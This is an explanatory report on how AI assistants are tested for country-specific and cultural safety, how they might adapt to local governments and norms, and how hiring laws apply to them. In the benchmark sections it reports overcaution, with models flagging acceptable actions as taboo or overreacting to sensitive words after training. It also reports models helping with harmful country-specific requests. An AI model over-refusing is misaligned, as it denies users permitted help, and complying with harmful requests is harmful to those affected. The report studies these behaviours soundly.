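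Even data from real applicants can fail to distinguish local groups. London was the most common city in the pymetrics records, and at least 6.6% of applicants lived in India, but the form offered only American racial categories. Indians of every caste, region and religion had to choose "Asian" or "Other". Suppose 80% of a company's Indian applicants come from dominant castes, and 60% of those applicants pass, compared with 40% of Indian applicants from other castes. The overall pass rate for Indians is 56%. If 60% of white applicants pass, the impact ratio is 0.93 for Indians as a whole, which gives the company no warning that the ratio for applicants from the other castes is 0.67.

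## Testing whether a response is safe in a given country

Safety tests written in English can miss dangers specific to one country, just as American racial categories can hide discrimination between groups in India. Most consist of requests that would be dangerous anywhere. Translating such a test into Korean does not add questions about frauds that exploit *jeonse*, the Korean system of lump-sum housing deposits.

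Translating a test also misses requests that look harmless but go wrong in only one country. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. A more serious mistake would be helping a tourist with a joke about the king in a country where insulting the monarchy could get them arrested.

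### A thousand everyday requests

Choi and colleagues tested whether models notice such details without being asked. Their benchmark covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, each in one main language. It groups the sensitivities into six categories: symbols and gifts, food, death and mourning, everyday conduct, hierarchy, and laws that people may break by accident.

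An AI model with web search proposed sensitivities for each country, both old customs and recent controversies, and wrote a short request that would unknowingly breach each one. A second model checked the proposals, two native speakers ranked them, and the researchers kept 20 per country. Claude Opus 4.6 then hid each breach in a longer task. In a scenario for Turkey, the user mentions throwing away bread, which is considered disrespectful there, but asks mainly about something else. After another automated check, the native speakers chose five scenarios for each sensitivity, 1,000 in total.

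The score is the share of relevant answers in which the model recognized the hidden problem. GPT-5.2 did the scoring, and it agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample of 350 answers. The researchers also asked about each sensitivity directly and, in a separate half of the benchmark, sent the models harmful requests adapted to each country. The table shows eight of the ten leading models:

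| Model | Noticed when asked directly | Noticed when hidden in a task | Gave some help with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 68.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.9% | 60.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% | 98.8% |
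| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% | 92.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural problems but helped with far more harmful requests than either Claude model. Across all ten models, those that helped with more harmful requests tended to detect fewer cultural problems (a correlation of −0.74), but this was largely due to the three models with downloadable weights. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.6, so the two scores may still be related, but a company can't infer one from the other.

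The study also covered 27 models built for particular countries, for a total of 37. Most of these local models detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country. The best was South Korea's EXAONE, at 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89% of the same Korean problems. Many of the local models are small, but Japan's very large Rakuten AI 3.0 detected only 13%. Training a model on a country's language evidently doesn't ensure that it will detect the country's taboos.

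The ten leading models averaged 69.5% for the United States and 37.7% for India. Each country had its own scenarios, so India's may have been harder. The averages also mix trivial mistakes with dangerous ones. Models detected legal problems more often than any other kind, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more than one in six.

Every scenario contains a problem, so a model that warned users about everything would score 100%. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for excessive caution by changing the country in a question. A green hat is a bad gift for a Chinese man, because it implies that his wife is unfaithful, but it is a fine gift in Saudi Arabia. On questions where the action was acceptable, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese.

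### Knowing a taboo and applying it

All ten leading models did worse when the problem was hidden in a task. On average they recognized 83.2% of the sensitivities when asked directly and 49.9% in the scenarios. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were almost equal on the direct questions but 39 percentage points apart in the scenarios. Some of the drop may be due to the scenarios' greater length and different framing rather than to culture. A study by He and colleagues found a similar gap in an older model. For 68% of the taboos they analysed in English, GPT-4o mini recognized the taboo when asked about it but ignored it in an ordinary conversation.

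In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat a custom with more respect when they know more about it. They collected 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries and had an AI model write five multiple-choice factual questions and five hostile prompts about each. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.6% of the factual questions correctly, but its average score for respect was 55.6%. For that model, the correlation between knowledge and respect was −0.05, and it was also close to zero for the other models.

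This is weaker evidence than the drop in the hidden scenarios. The models knew most of the facts, so their knowledge varied too little to correlate with much. The hostile prompts also measure something slightly different, which is whether a model goes along with the user. When asked to criticize Vietnamese ancestor worship, Llama wrote that the practice might be seen as a moral failing. A model could know everything about the practice and still write that on request. Some users also have good reasons to ask for criticism of a custom.

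The proposed remedy is to train the model further on pairs of answers, making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The better answer in each pair is respectful and uses facts about the custom, while the worse one is either offensive or polite but so general that it could be about any country. This training raised Llama's respect score by 12 points, to 67.6%, and hardly changed its factual accuracy.

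All the training examples concerned China, but respect scores rose in all 22 countries. China's score rose by 12.6 points, while Japan's and South Korea's each rose by 14.7. If the same happens with larger models, developers may not need examples from every country. But if Llama had learned to apply facts about China, China should have gained the most. Llama may instead have learned to use what it knows about any custom, or just to defend whatever a user attacks, and the respect score can't distinguish between these.

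He and colleagues found that such training can also make a model less accurate. They trained a small Qwen model on questions with hidden taboos, and the share of its answers that violated a taboo fell from 67.5% to 22%. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69% because it began to overreact to sensitive words. Adding questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, reduced this side effect.

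### Children's questions in four countries

Whether an answer suits a country also depends on who is asking. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to self-harm. They told 13 models the child's age and country (China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan). DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the country, including its assumptions about family roles and where it told the child to seek help.

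Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. The best model, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored above 4.2 in every country and reached 4.88 for Nigeria. All the models scored well on harmless requests for information in every country, but they differed much more on self-harm, family, school, online safety and sexual content, especially for Pakistan and India. A model that handles homework well but gives a Pakistani child poor advice about a violent relative could therefore still have a high average score across all subjects and countries.

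The ranking of countries is less reliable because the judge applied different rules to each one. The researchers compiled these rules from public sources, and Nigeria's may be easier to satisfy. The test also used only English questions. In a separate test of four languages, answers in Urdu scored lowest, so a Pakistani child who writes in Urdu may get worse answers than these scores suggest.

Arif and colleagues also had three people from each country compare 50 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Each pair had one answer from Qwen and one from a model the researchers had trained for child safety. Annotators agreed least in Nigeria, the country with the highest automated scores. They agreed only 33% of the time, which is what we would expect if they had picked at random from the three options. One Nigerian preferred the child-safety model in 6% of cases, while the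 other two preferred it in about 60%.

### Who speaks for a country

The native speakers who selected scenarios for Choi and colleagues all had at least a bachelor's degree, and half were co-authors. Two educated people can confirm that a taboo exists, but they may not know how strongly a farmer or a religious minority feels about it. Kang and colleagues relied mostly on outsiders, taking their descriptions from China's foreign ministry, an Australian educational website and a company that trains people to work across cultures.

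*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects to treating nations as single cultures, since borders are political and countries contain many ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. One benchmark it criticizes put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. The objection is sound, but laws and press codes usually apply to a whole country, so it still makes sense to test compliance with them by country.

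Recruiting more annotators helps only if the test preserves their disagreements. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether someone should follow a local norm or a personal preference in various situations. People agreed least about their own country, perhaps because they judged unfamiliar countries by simple stereotypes. Some models often chose the majority's answer, but they were poor at identifying the situations that divided people. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24. A test with one correct answer per question would not detect this weakness.

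### Judges with the same blind spots

Most of these benchmarks use AI models to score the answers. If a model hasn't learned that the scent of jasmine is associated with funerals in Indonesia, it can't flag the mistake when another model uses it as a pleasant city smell in a story. In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from four countries marked errors in 1,050 long answers. No AI judge found more than 48% of the errors the people found, and the judges were especially likely to overlook wrong associations and missing context.

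This is consistent with the 87.6% agreement that Choi and colleagues reported, because their judge only had to decide whether an answer recognized one planted problem, which is easier than finding unknown errors in a long text. But they checked the judge in only seven of the ten countries, leaving out France, Indonesia and Türkiye.

An AI judge that works for one community can fail for another, so checking it in one country doesn't guarantee that it will work in the next. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI judges with people from five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. The judges' scores closely followed those of Luo raters but not those of AmaXhosa raters. Xichangana raters gave the stories an average of 24.5, while the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The judge in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) was also more generous than the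 human annotator on every measure.

### Unstable answers to value surveys

Some researchers skip these judgements and give models a survey of values, then compare the answers with those of people in different countries. The answers are often too unstable for this. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international surveys to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across repeated runs to the spread across reworded prompts, then divided the total by the spread between models:

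noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 between runs and 0.7 between prompts, while the models differ from each other by 1.0. The ratio of noise to the difference between models is (0.5 + 0.7) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the noise is larger than the difference the survey is meant to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases. Adding the two sources of noise makes this a strict test, because independent sources partly cancel out. Combining them in the usual way, as the square root of 0.5² + 0.7², would give a ratio of 0.86, and the answer would pass.

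Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model about as far on a map of cultural values as the distance between some countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed answers more than real differences between countries did. A single survey is therefore weak evidence for a company's claim that its assistant shares a country's values.

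### Testing a news assistant in Norway

The six categories in the benchmark by Choi and colleagues do not include news, hiring or political advice. The closest test is *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), which measured political bias, among other behaviours, in scenarios set in 12 countries. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for bias when the scenario named no country, but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries and 1.2 for Egypt. The scenarios without a country were mostly about American-style disputes between conservatives and progressives, while the non-Western ones raised religious and colonial issues.

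Claude may be more balanced on Egyptian politics, or the AI judge may be missing bias there. The judge matched the majority of human annotators in only 67.7% of cases. The annotators often disagreed with each other, and answers were the same across all 12 countries for only one of 11 questions about what counted as problematic behaviour. The scenarios concerned work, health and family life, so the test provides little evidence of how an assistant would advise a voter.

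A better test would cover one role in one country. For news, Norway would be a good place to start because its journalists have a written press code and a body that rules on complaints. ChatGPT named a young victim in its answer to NRK, which shows that the risk is real. Testers can measure whether an assistant follows the code without deciding whether it should.

Testers could write 100 pairs of ordinary questions with the help of Norwegian editors. One question in a pair might concern a trial with a child victim, and the other a politician convicted of fraud. An assistant would fail the first by naming the child and the second by withholding the politician's name. The pairing would stop an overcautious assistant from getting a perfect score. The testers would ask each question several times, in different wordings and in both written forms of Norwegian, with web search on and from a server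 in Norway.

Editors, lawyers and ordinary readers, including Sámi and immigrant readers, would judge the answers without knowing which product each came from. The testers would count breaches of the press code separately from answers that only some readers found offensive, and would publish how the panel had split. They would score the quality of the Norwegian separately, since *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that competence in a language and in a culture can be independent. An AI judge could take over routine scoring once its scores had matched the panel's on a fresh set of answers. That set should include answers with something missing, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the judge it examined was worse at noticing omissions.

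If an assistant answered 100 independent questions without wrongly naming anyone, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 independent questions without a failure, and repeating the same 100 questions three times would not be enough.

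## How far an assistant should adapt to local norms and governments

Testers can measure whether an assistant follows a country's rules, but someone has to decide which rules it should follow. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on the social network X. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The case concerned about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), and Turkey did not ban Grok outright.

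An assistant could apply one standard in every country, adapt to local law and culture, let users or communities set the standard, or change its manner from country to country but never the facts it gives. Each of these positions has serious advocates.

### Culture, law and a government's wishes

The Ankara order mixed culture, law and the government's preferences. Many Turks revere Atatürk and dislike insults to their religion. Insulting the president is a crime under Turkish law. The president's government presumably prefers less criticism of him, whether or not it is legal.

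Other Turkish cases have little to do with culture. Courts have blocked at least 12 Grok posts since February 2025 on grounds of national security and public order, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). The posts concerned allegations such as fake diplomas, stock market manipulation, and a civil service job for a deputy minister's relative who had not taken the required exam. Some of these allegations may be false, since Grok makes mistakes, but a false claim about a diploma hardly threatens national security and can be addressed with a correction or a defamation case. In September 2025 a court also ordered Grok's entire X account blocked, but nobody had enforced the order by August 2026.

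Governments also present their own policies as the country's culture. On 30 September 2026 Turkey's Justice Ministry said a court had ordered a block on the independent news site T24 over "LGBT propaganda", according to Reuters' *Turkish court orders access ban on popular news portal over 'LGBTQ+ propaganda'* (2026). Earlier that month the authorities had jailed dozens of people in an investigation of LGBTQ+ groups, which the government said was meant to protect children and family values. But T24's readers are part of Turkish culture too. Turkey's blocking orders also reach well beyond family values; Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that they have covered journalists and accounts posting about a climate summit.

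A company that wants to adapt its assistant to a country needs different evidence for public opinion, the law and officials' wishes. Surveys can show what people think and how much they disagree. Governments publish their laws, and courts can sometimes overturn them. An official's wishes may reach a company in a private meeting, with no text that users or judges can examine.

### One standard everywhere

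In October 2026 Human Rights Watch, Article 19 and 19 other organizations urged X and other platforms to resist Turkish orders to block accounts, which they said violated freedom of expression (Associated Press, *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders*, 2026). The argument also applies to assistants. If officials can suppress accusations against themselves, people need a source that those officials don't control. The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır has warned that stopping AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship, Stockholm Center for Freedom reports. Such a restriction would reach further than blocking a single post, because everyone who later asked about the subject would go without an answer.

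A standard based on human rights still allows some restrictions. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law and be necessary for a purpose such as national security or protecting other people's rights. A rule against naming child victims could pass that test, but blocking allegations about an official's relative probably could not. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) similarly distinguishes Iran's internet blackout, which it calls censorship, from limits on the sexualized deepfakes that Grok made of people without their consent. *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026) reports that Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok over such images in January 2026, citing human rights.

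Critics reply that a supposedly universal standard may be one country's norms. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that language models often have a male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspective. OpenAI offers other countries customized versions of ChatGPT, but it does so "in coordination with the US government", which won't reassure people who worry about American influence.

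This objection is a good one against using a model's existing habits as the standard, but it is weaker against using human rights treaties. More than 170 countries, including Turkey, have joined the Covenant. The treaties do not simply reflect American norms, since the United States has never ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which nearly every other country has joined. However, China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has not joined. The treaties are also too general to settle most everyday questions of tone or custom, and a private company would be interpreting them instead of a court.

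### Local law and local culture

Governments are the main advocates of local adaptation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that they consistently ask for AI they can build with OpenAI, not just a translated product. The best argument for deferring to governments is that voters can remove one that passes a bad speech law, but can't remove the executives of a foreign AI company.

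This argument has little force where citizens can't vote out their rulers. In February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Unlike fluency in the dialect, which serves the people who speak it, that political line serves the government. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless describes the programme behind its partnership with the UAE as "rooted in democratic values".

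China has the most developed rules on what models may say. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on forbidden subjects, but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to discuss politics in an approved way instead of refusing the subject altogether, and users are less likely to notice this than a refusal. A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

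### The American order on ideological neutrality

The US order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is much narrower, because it covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

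The order cites a real failure of accuracy, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But its neutrality rule is not neutral, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its list of objectionable concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A cautious company might train its model to avoid both, although an official who asks an assistant about discrimination in hiring may need them explained.

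The order is less restrictive than it sounds, because a company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results, so that buyers can see any ideological judgements built into it. Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It was issued in December 2025 and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) judged that the guidance read much like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

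Agencies have since diverged. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies criticized a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" at factual answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon kept the original language, and its memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). In practice, the meaning of neutrality will depend on the tests that agencies choose,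 and a new administration could change tests written by its predecessor's appointees.

### Standards set by users or communities

Sorensen and colleagues object to training models towards an average of people's preferences, because this treats disagreement as noise. They call the alternative pluralistic alignment and define three forms of it:

- In Overton pluralism, the answer covers every reasonable view. A view is reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it.
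- In steerable pluralism, the answer faithfully reflects a perspective that somebody has chosen, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value.
- In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 70% of a country's people support a law, the model supports it in about 70% of its answers.

With a pluralistic assistant, neither a company nor a government has to pick one correct opinion for everybody. Overton pluralism, which presents the range of reasonable answers, suits a news source or political adviser best. Distributional pluralism, which gives each answer as often as the population does, suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but a voter who got one answer at random would learn little from it.

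Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying the population. In a country whose government controls the media, a survey could find wide support for an official falsehood, which would then count as a reasonable view. The researchers' definitions offer some protection because they treat a conclusively verifiable answer as correct rather than as one view among several. But many disputed claims, such as those about who organized a protest, are hard to verify. Stating how much evidence supports each view would help, though Sorensen and colleagues noted that the models of 2024 were bad at this.

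National averages can also hide the views of the people who most need representation. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so the national average is 50%. If a country were divided this way, a model that swapped the two groups' preferences would misrepresent both but still get a perfect score on a test of national averages.

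Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, of which 29 clearly stated both the intended kind of pluralism and whose views were measured. Four of the 29 were meant to cover the range of views in a population as a whole, but none did so country by country or for particular social groups, where such research would be most useful. Methods for presenting several views are getting simpler. An earlier system combined several community-specific models and used another to merge their answers, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this.

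### Adapting manner but not facts

OpenAI's published policy is that localization may change language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." A pilot in Estonia, for example, adapts ChatGPT to the local school curriculum. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to state in each response what kind of information is missing and why.

The argument for this position is that the right form of address, examples and local office depend on who is asking, while what happened at a protest is the same for everyone.

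OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, leaves gaps in its limits on localization. The limits don't apply to changes made to comply with the law. In those cases, a notice that facts were left out keeps the answer honest, but the user still doesn't get the facts. The limits also bind only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow them but does not require it, so a special version for a government might not be subject to them.

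The ranking of the rules leaves a less obvious gap. In the October 2025 version, localization may override only principles at the lowest level, called "guideline", and the principle that no topic is off limits is a guideline. A localized ChatGPT could therefore apparently avoid a subject even if no law required it. Another rule lists refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users, but it concerns the assistant's own agenda, not a government's.

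Under the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, though not necessarily why, whatever a business has instructed. That is a weaker promise than OpenAI's, but it also covers products that other companies build. Google's policy is to follow local law on names and borders in local versions of Maps. In February 2025, Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names elsewhere. It is hard to say whether a name is manner or substance, because the map shows everyone the same water but the American name came from a presidential order.

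### Three test cases

The four positions give these answers:

| Position | A question about a banned protest | An employer asks to filter by age or marital status, where lawful | A voter asks for a party recommendation, where law forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard everywhere | Full account | Refuse | Same answer as in any other country |
| Local law and culture | Leave out what the law bans | Filter | Refuse |
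| Users or communities decide | Depends on whose standard counts | Filter if employers decide, probably not if applicants do | Recommend if the voter decides |
| Adapt manner, not facts | Full account with local context | No clear answer | No clear answer |

When an assistant reports news, it works well to adapt its manner to local norms but keep the facts the same. That rule is not enough to decide how far an assistant should adapt when it filters job applicants or recommends a party, because those are not statements of fact.

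The *Model Spec* uses Tiananmen Square as its example for questions about a protest. The approved answer describes the pro-democracy demonstrations and massacre of 1989 and explains that China censors the subject. Refusing to answer or describing the square only as a cultural landmark breaks the rules. An assistant can treat disputed territory the same way, telling users everywhere that Russia controls Crimea and that most countries recognize it as part of Ukraine.

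A company faces a hard choice when a government forbids such an answer. Complying deprives people of an outside source where they most need one, but refusing may lead the government to block the assistant altogether, so that people also lose its help with medicine and schoolwork. X has tried a middle course with a Turkish order to block an opposition politician's campaign account, obeying the order while challenging it in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu's campaign account*).

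A company could have its assistant leave out only what a written law clearly requires and tell the user about the omission, and it could contest the law where courts allow it. Users who know something is missing can at least look elsewhere. If a government forbids even telling users about the omission, the assistant is not fit for use as a news source on that subject, and the company should not offer it as one. Albergotti argues that governments will find AI harder to control than social media because people can run open models on their own devices. But a downloaded model is not necessarily independent, as DeepSeek's answers about China show.

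Letting users set the standard is reasonable when they bear the consequences, but the employer's request differs because the harm falls on applicants, who have no say in what the employer types. Local law also gives the assistant less reason to comply if it permits a filter without requiring one. The *Model Spec* makes this distinction by telling the assistant not to discriminate by demographic details "unless legally or contextually required", as with a minimum age for a service. No business or user can override the rule. However, "contextually required" is vague, and an employer might claim that it covers a preference for young waiters.

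Content rules can be stricter than hiring practice. China's measures require AI companies to prevent discrimination by sex and age, so a Chinese assistant that refused to filter applicants on those grounds could be following local rules. Refusing keeps the assistant from applying the filter by default to thousands of applicants, though a determined employer can easily sort a spreadsheet by date of birth. The assistant can still offer to screen for skills that the job needs.

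The party recommendation is the easiest of the three, at least where a law like Brazil's bans it. Voters lose little if the assistant refuses, because assistants have been poor at matching voters to parties and can still explain what each party proposes. Custom alone is a weaker reason to refuse, because a private question to an assistant embarrasses nobody, even in a country where people consider it rude to discuss their vote.

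A ban on recommendations also treats every party alike. But a company should resist a ban on describing the opposition's programme, even if the government calls it election law, because it would treat parties unequally and deprive voters of facts they need.

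## Laws and company policies for each role

Far more law applies to hiring than to news or political advice, mainly because employers were subject to discrimination law long before they used AI. But legislators wrote few of the rules with general-purpose assistants in mind, so it is often unclear whether they cover ChatGPT or Claude.

### Hiring in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies that sell or use systems it classes as high-risk, including those for recruiting and selecting people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives CV screening and shortlisting as examples. A company that sells such a system will have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer using it will have to put competent people in charge of it, keep its logs and tell applicants about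 it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay also widened an exemption for systems already on the market. The duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date, which is now later. A screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years if the vendor doesn't change its design significantly. Vendors that build on language models may struggle to keep the exemption because the models change often, but it isn't clear whether replacing one model with another counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

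Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive. Applicants have the opposite complaint, because they must wait another 16 months for the protection. Until then, they can rely on ordinary discrimination law and on data protection law, which restricts important decisions made entirely by software.

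The Omnibus lets employers that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously only the companies that supplied the systems were allowed to do this. The change should make bias easier to find, because an employer can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing its applicants' ethnicity.

### When a general assistant counts as a hiring tool

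Whether these duties apply to ChatGPT depends on its intended purpose, which regulators judge from its maker's instructions, advertising and terms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system presented as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its maker consistently excludes them. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many AI companies advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment.

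OpenAI's usage policy doesn't exclude hiring either, but it forbids automated employment decisions without human review. This implies that ChatGPT may help with decisions that a person reviews. However, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. If the final guidelines keep this approach, ChatGPT could well count as a high-risk hiring system. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

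If OpenAI excluded hiring everywhere, legal responsibility could pass to its customers. A business that repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the legal duties of a provider. A small firm that sets up an assistant to rank résumés might then have to document a model whose training data it has never seen. This seems a poor way to allocate responsibility, although it would discourage firms from improvising hiring systems.

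### Hiring rules elsewhere

| Place | Start date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced from 5 July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to applicants |
| California | 1 October 2025 | Discrimination rules cover automated tools; employers keep records for four years |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice to applicants |
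| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Risk management, explanations and human oversight for "high-impact" AI |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Notice, explanation of rejections, human review |
| European Union | 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems |

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest of these laws and the only one with much evidence on compliance. Its audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

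In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers subject to New York City's Local Law 144 and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions, and outsiders can't easily check that claim. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

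Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A legal challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

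Colorado's new law focuses on what happens after an employer rejects an applicant. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, says the employer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. Applicants can correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

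These rights help an applicant whom the software rejected because of a factual mistake, such as a missing qualification. They are much less useful against bias, because applicants see only their own result and can't tell that people with other names did better. Wilson and colleagues' experiment on human review suggests that the reviewer may not notice the bias either.

California and Illinois still focus on discrimination itself. Illinois also forbids employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. From January 2027, separate privacy rules in California will require many businesses that use automated tools for important decisions to tell applicants.

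South Korea's AI Basic Act broadly resembles the EU's AI Act, and its "high-impact" category includes hiring. But its main duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. An employer that only uses such a service is generally classed as a "user" and does not have these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

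### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and been turned down every time.

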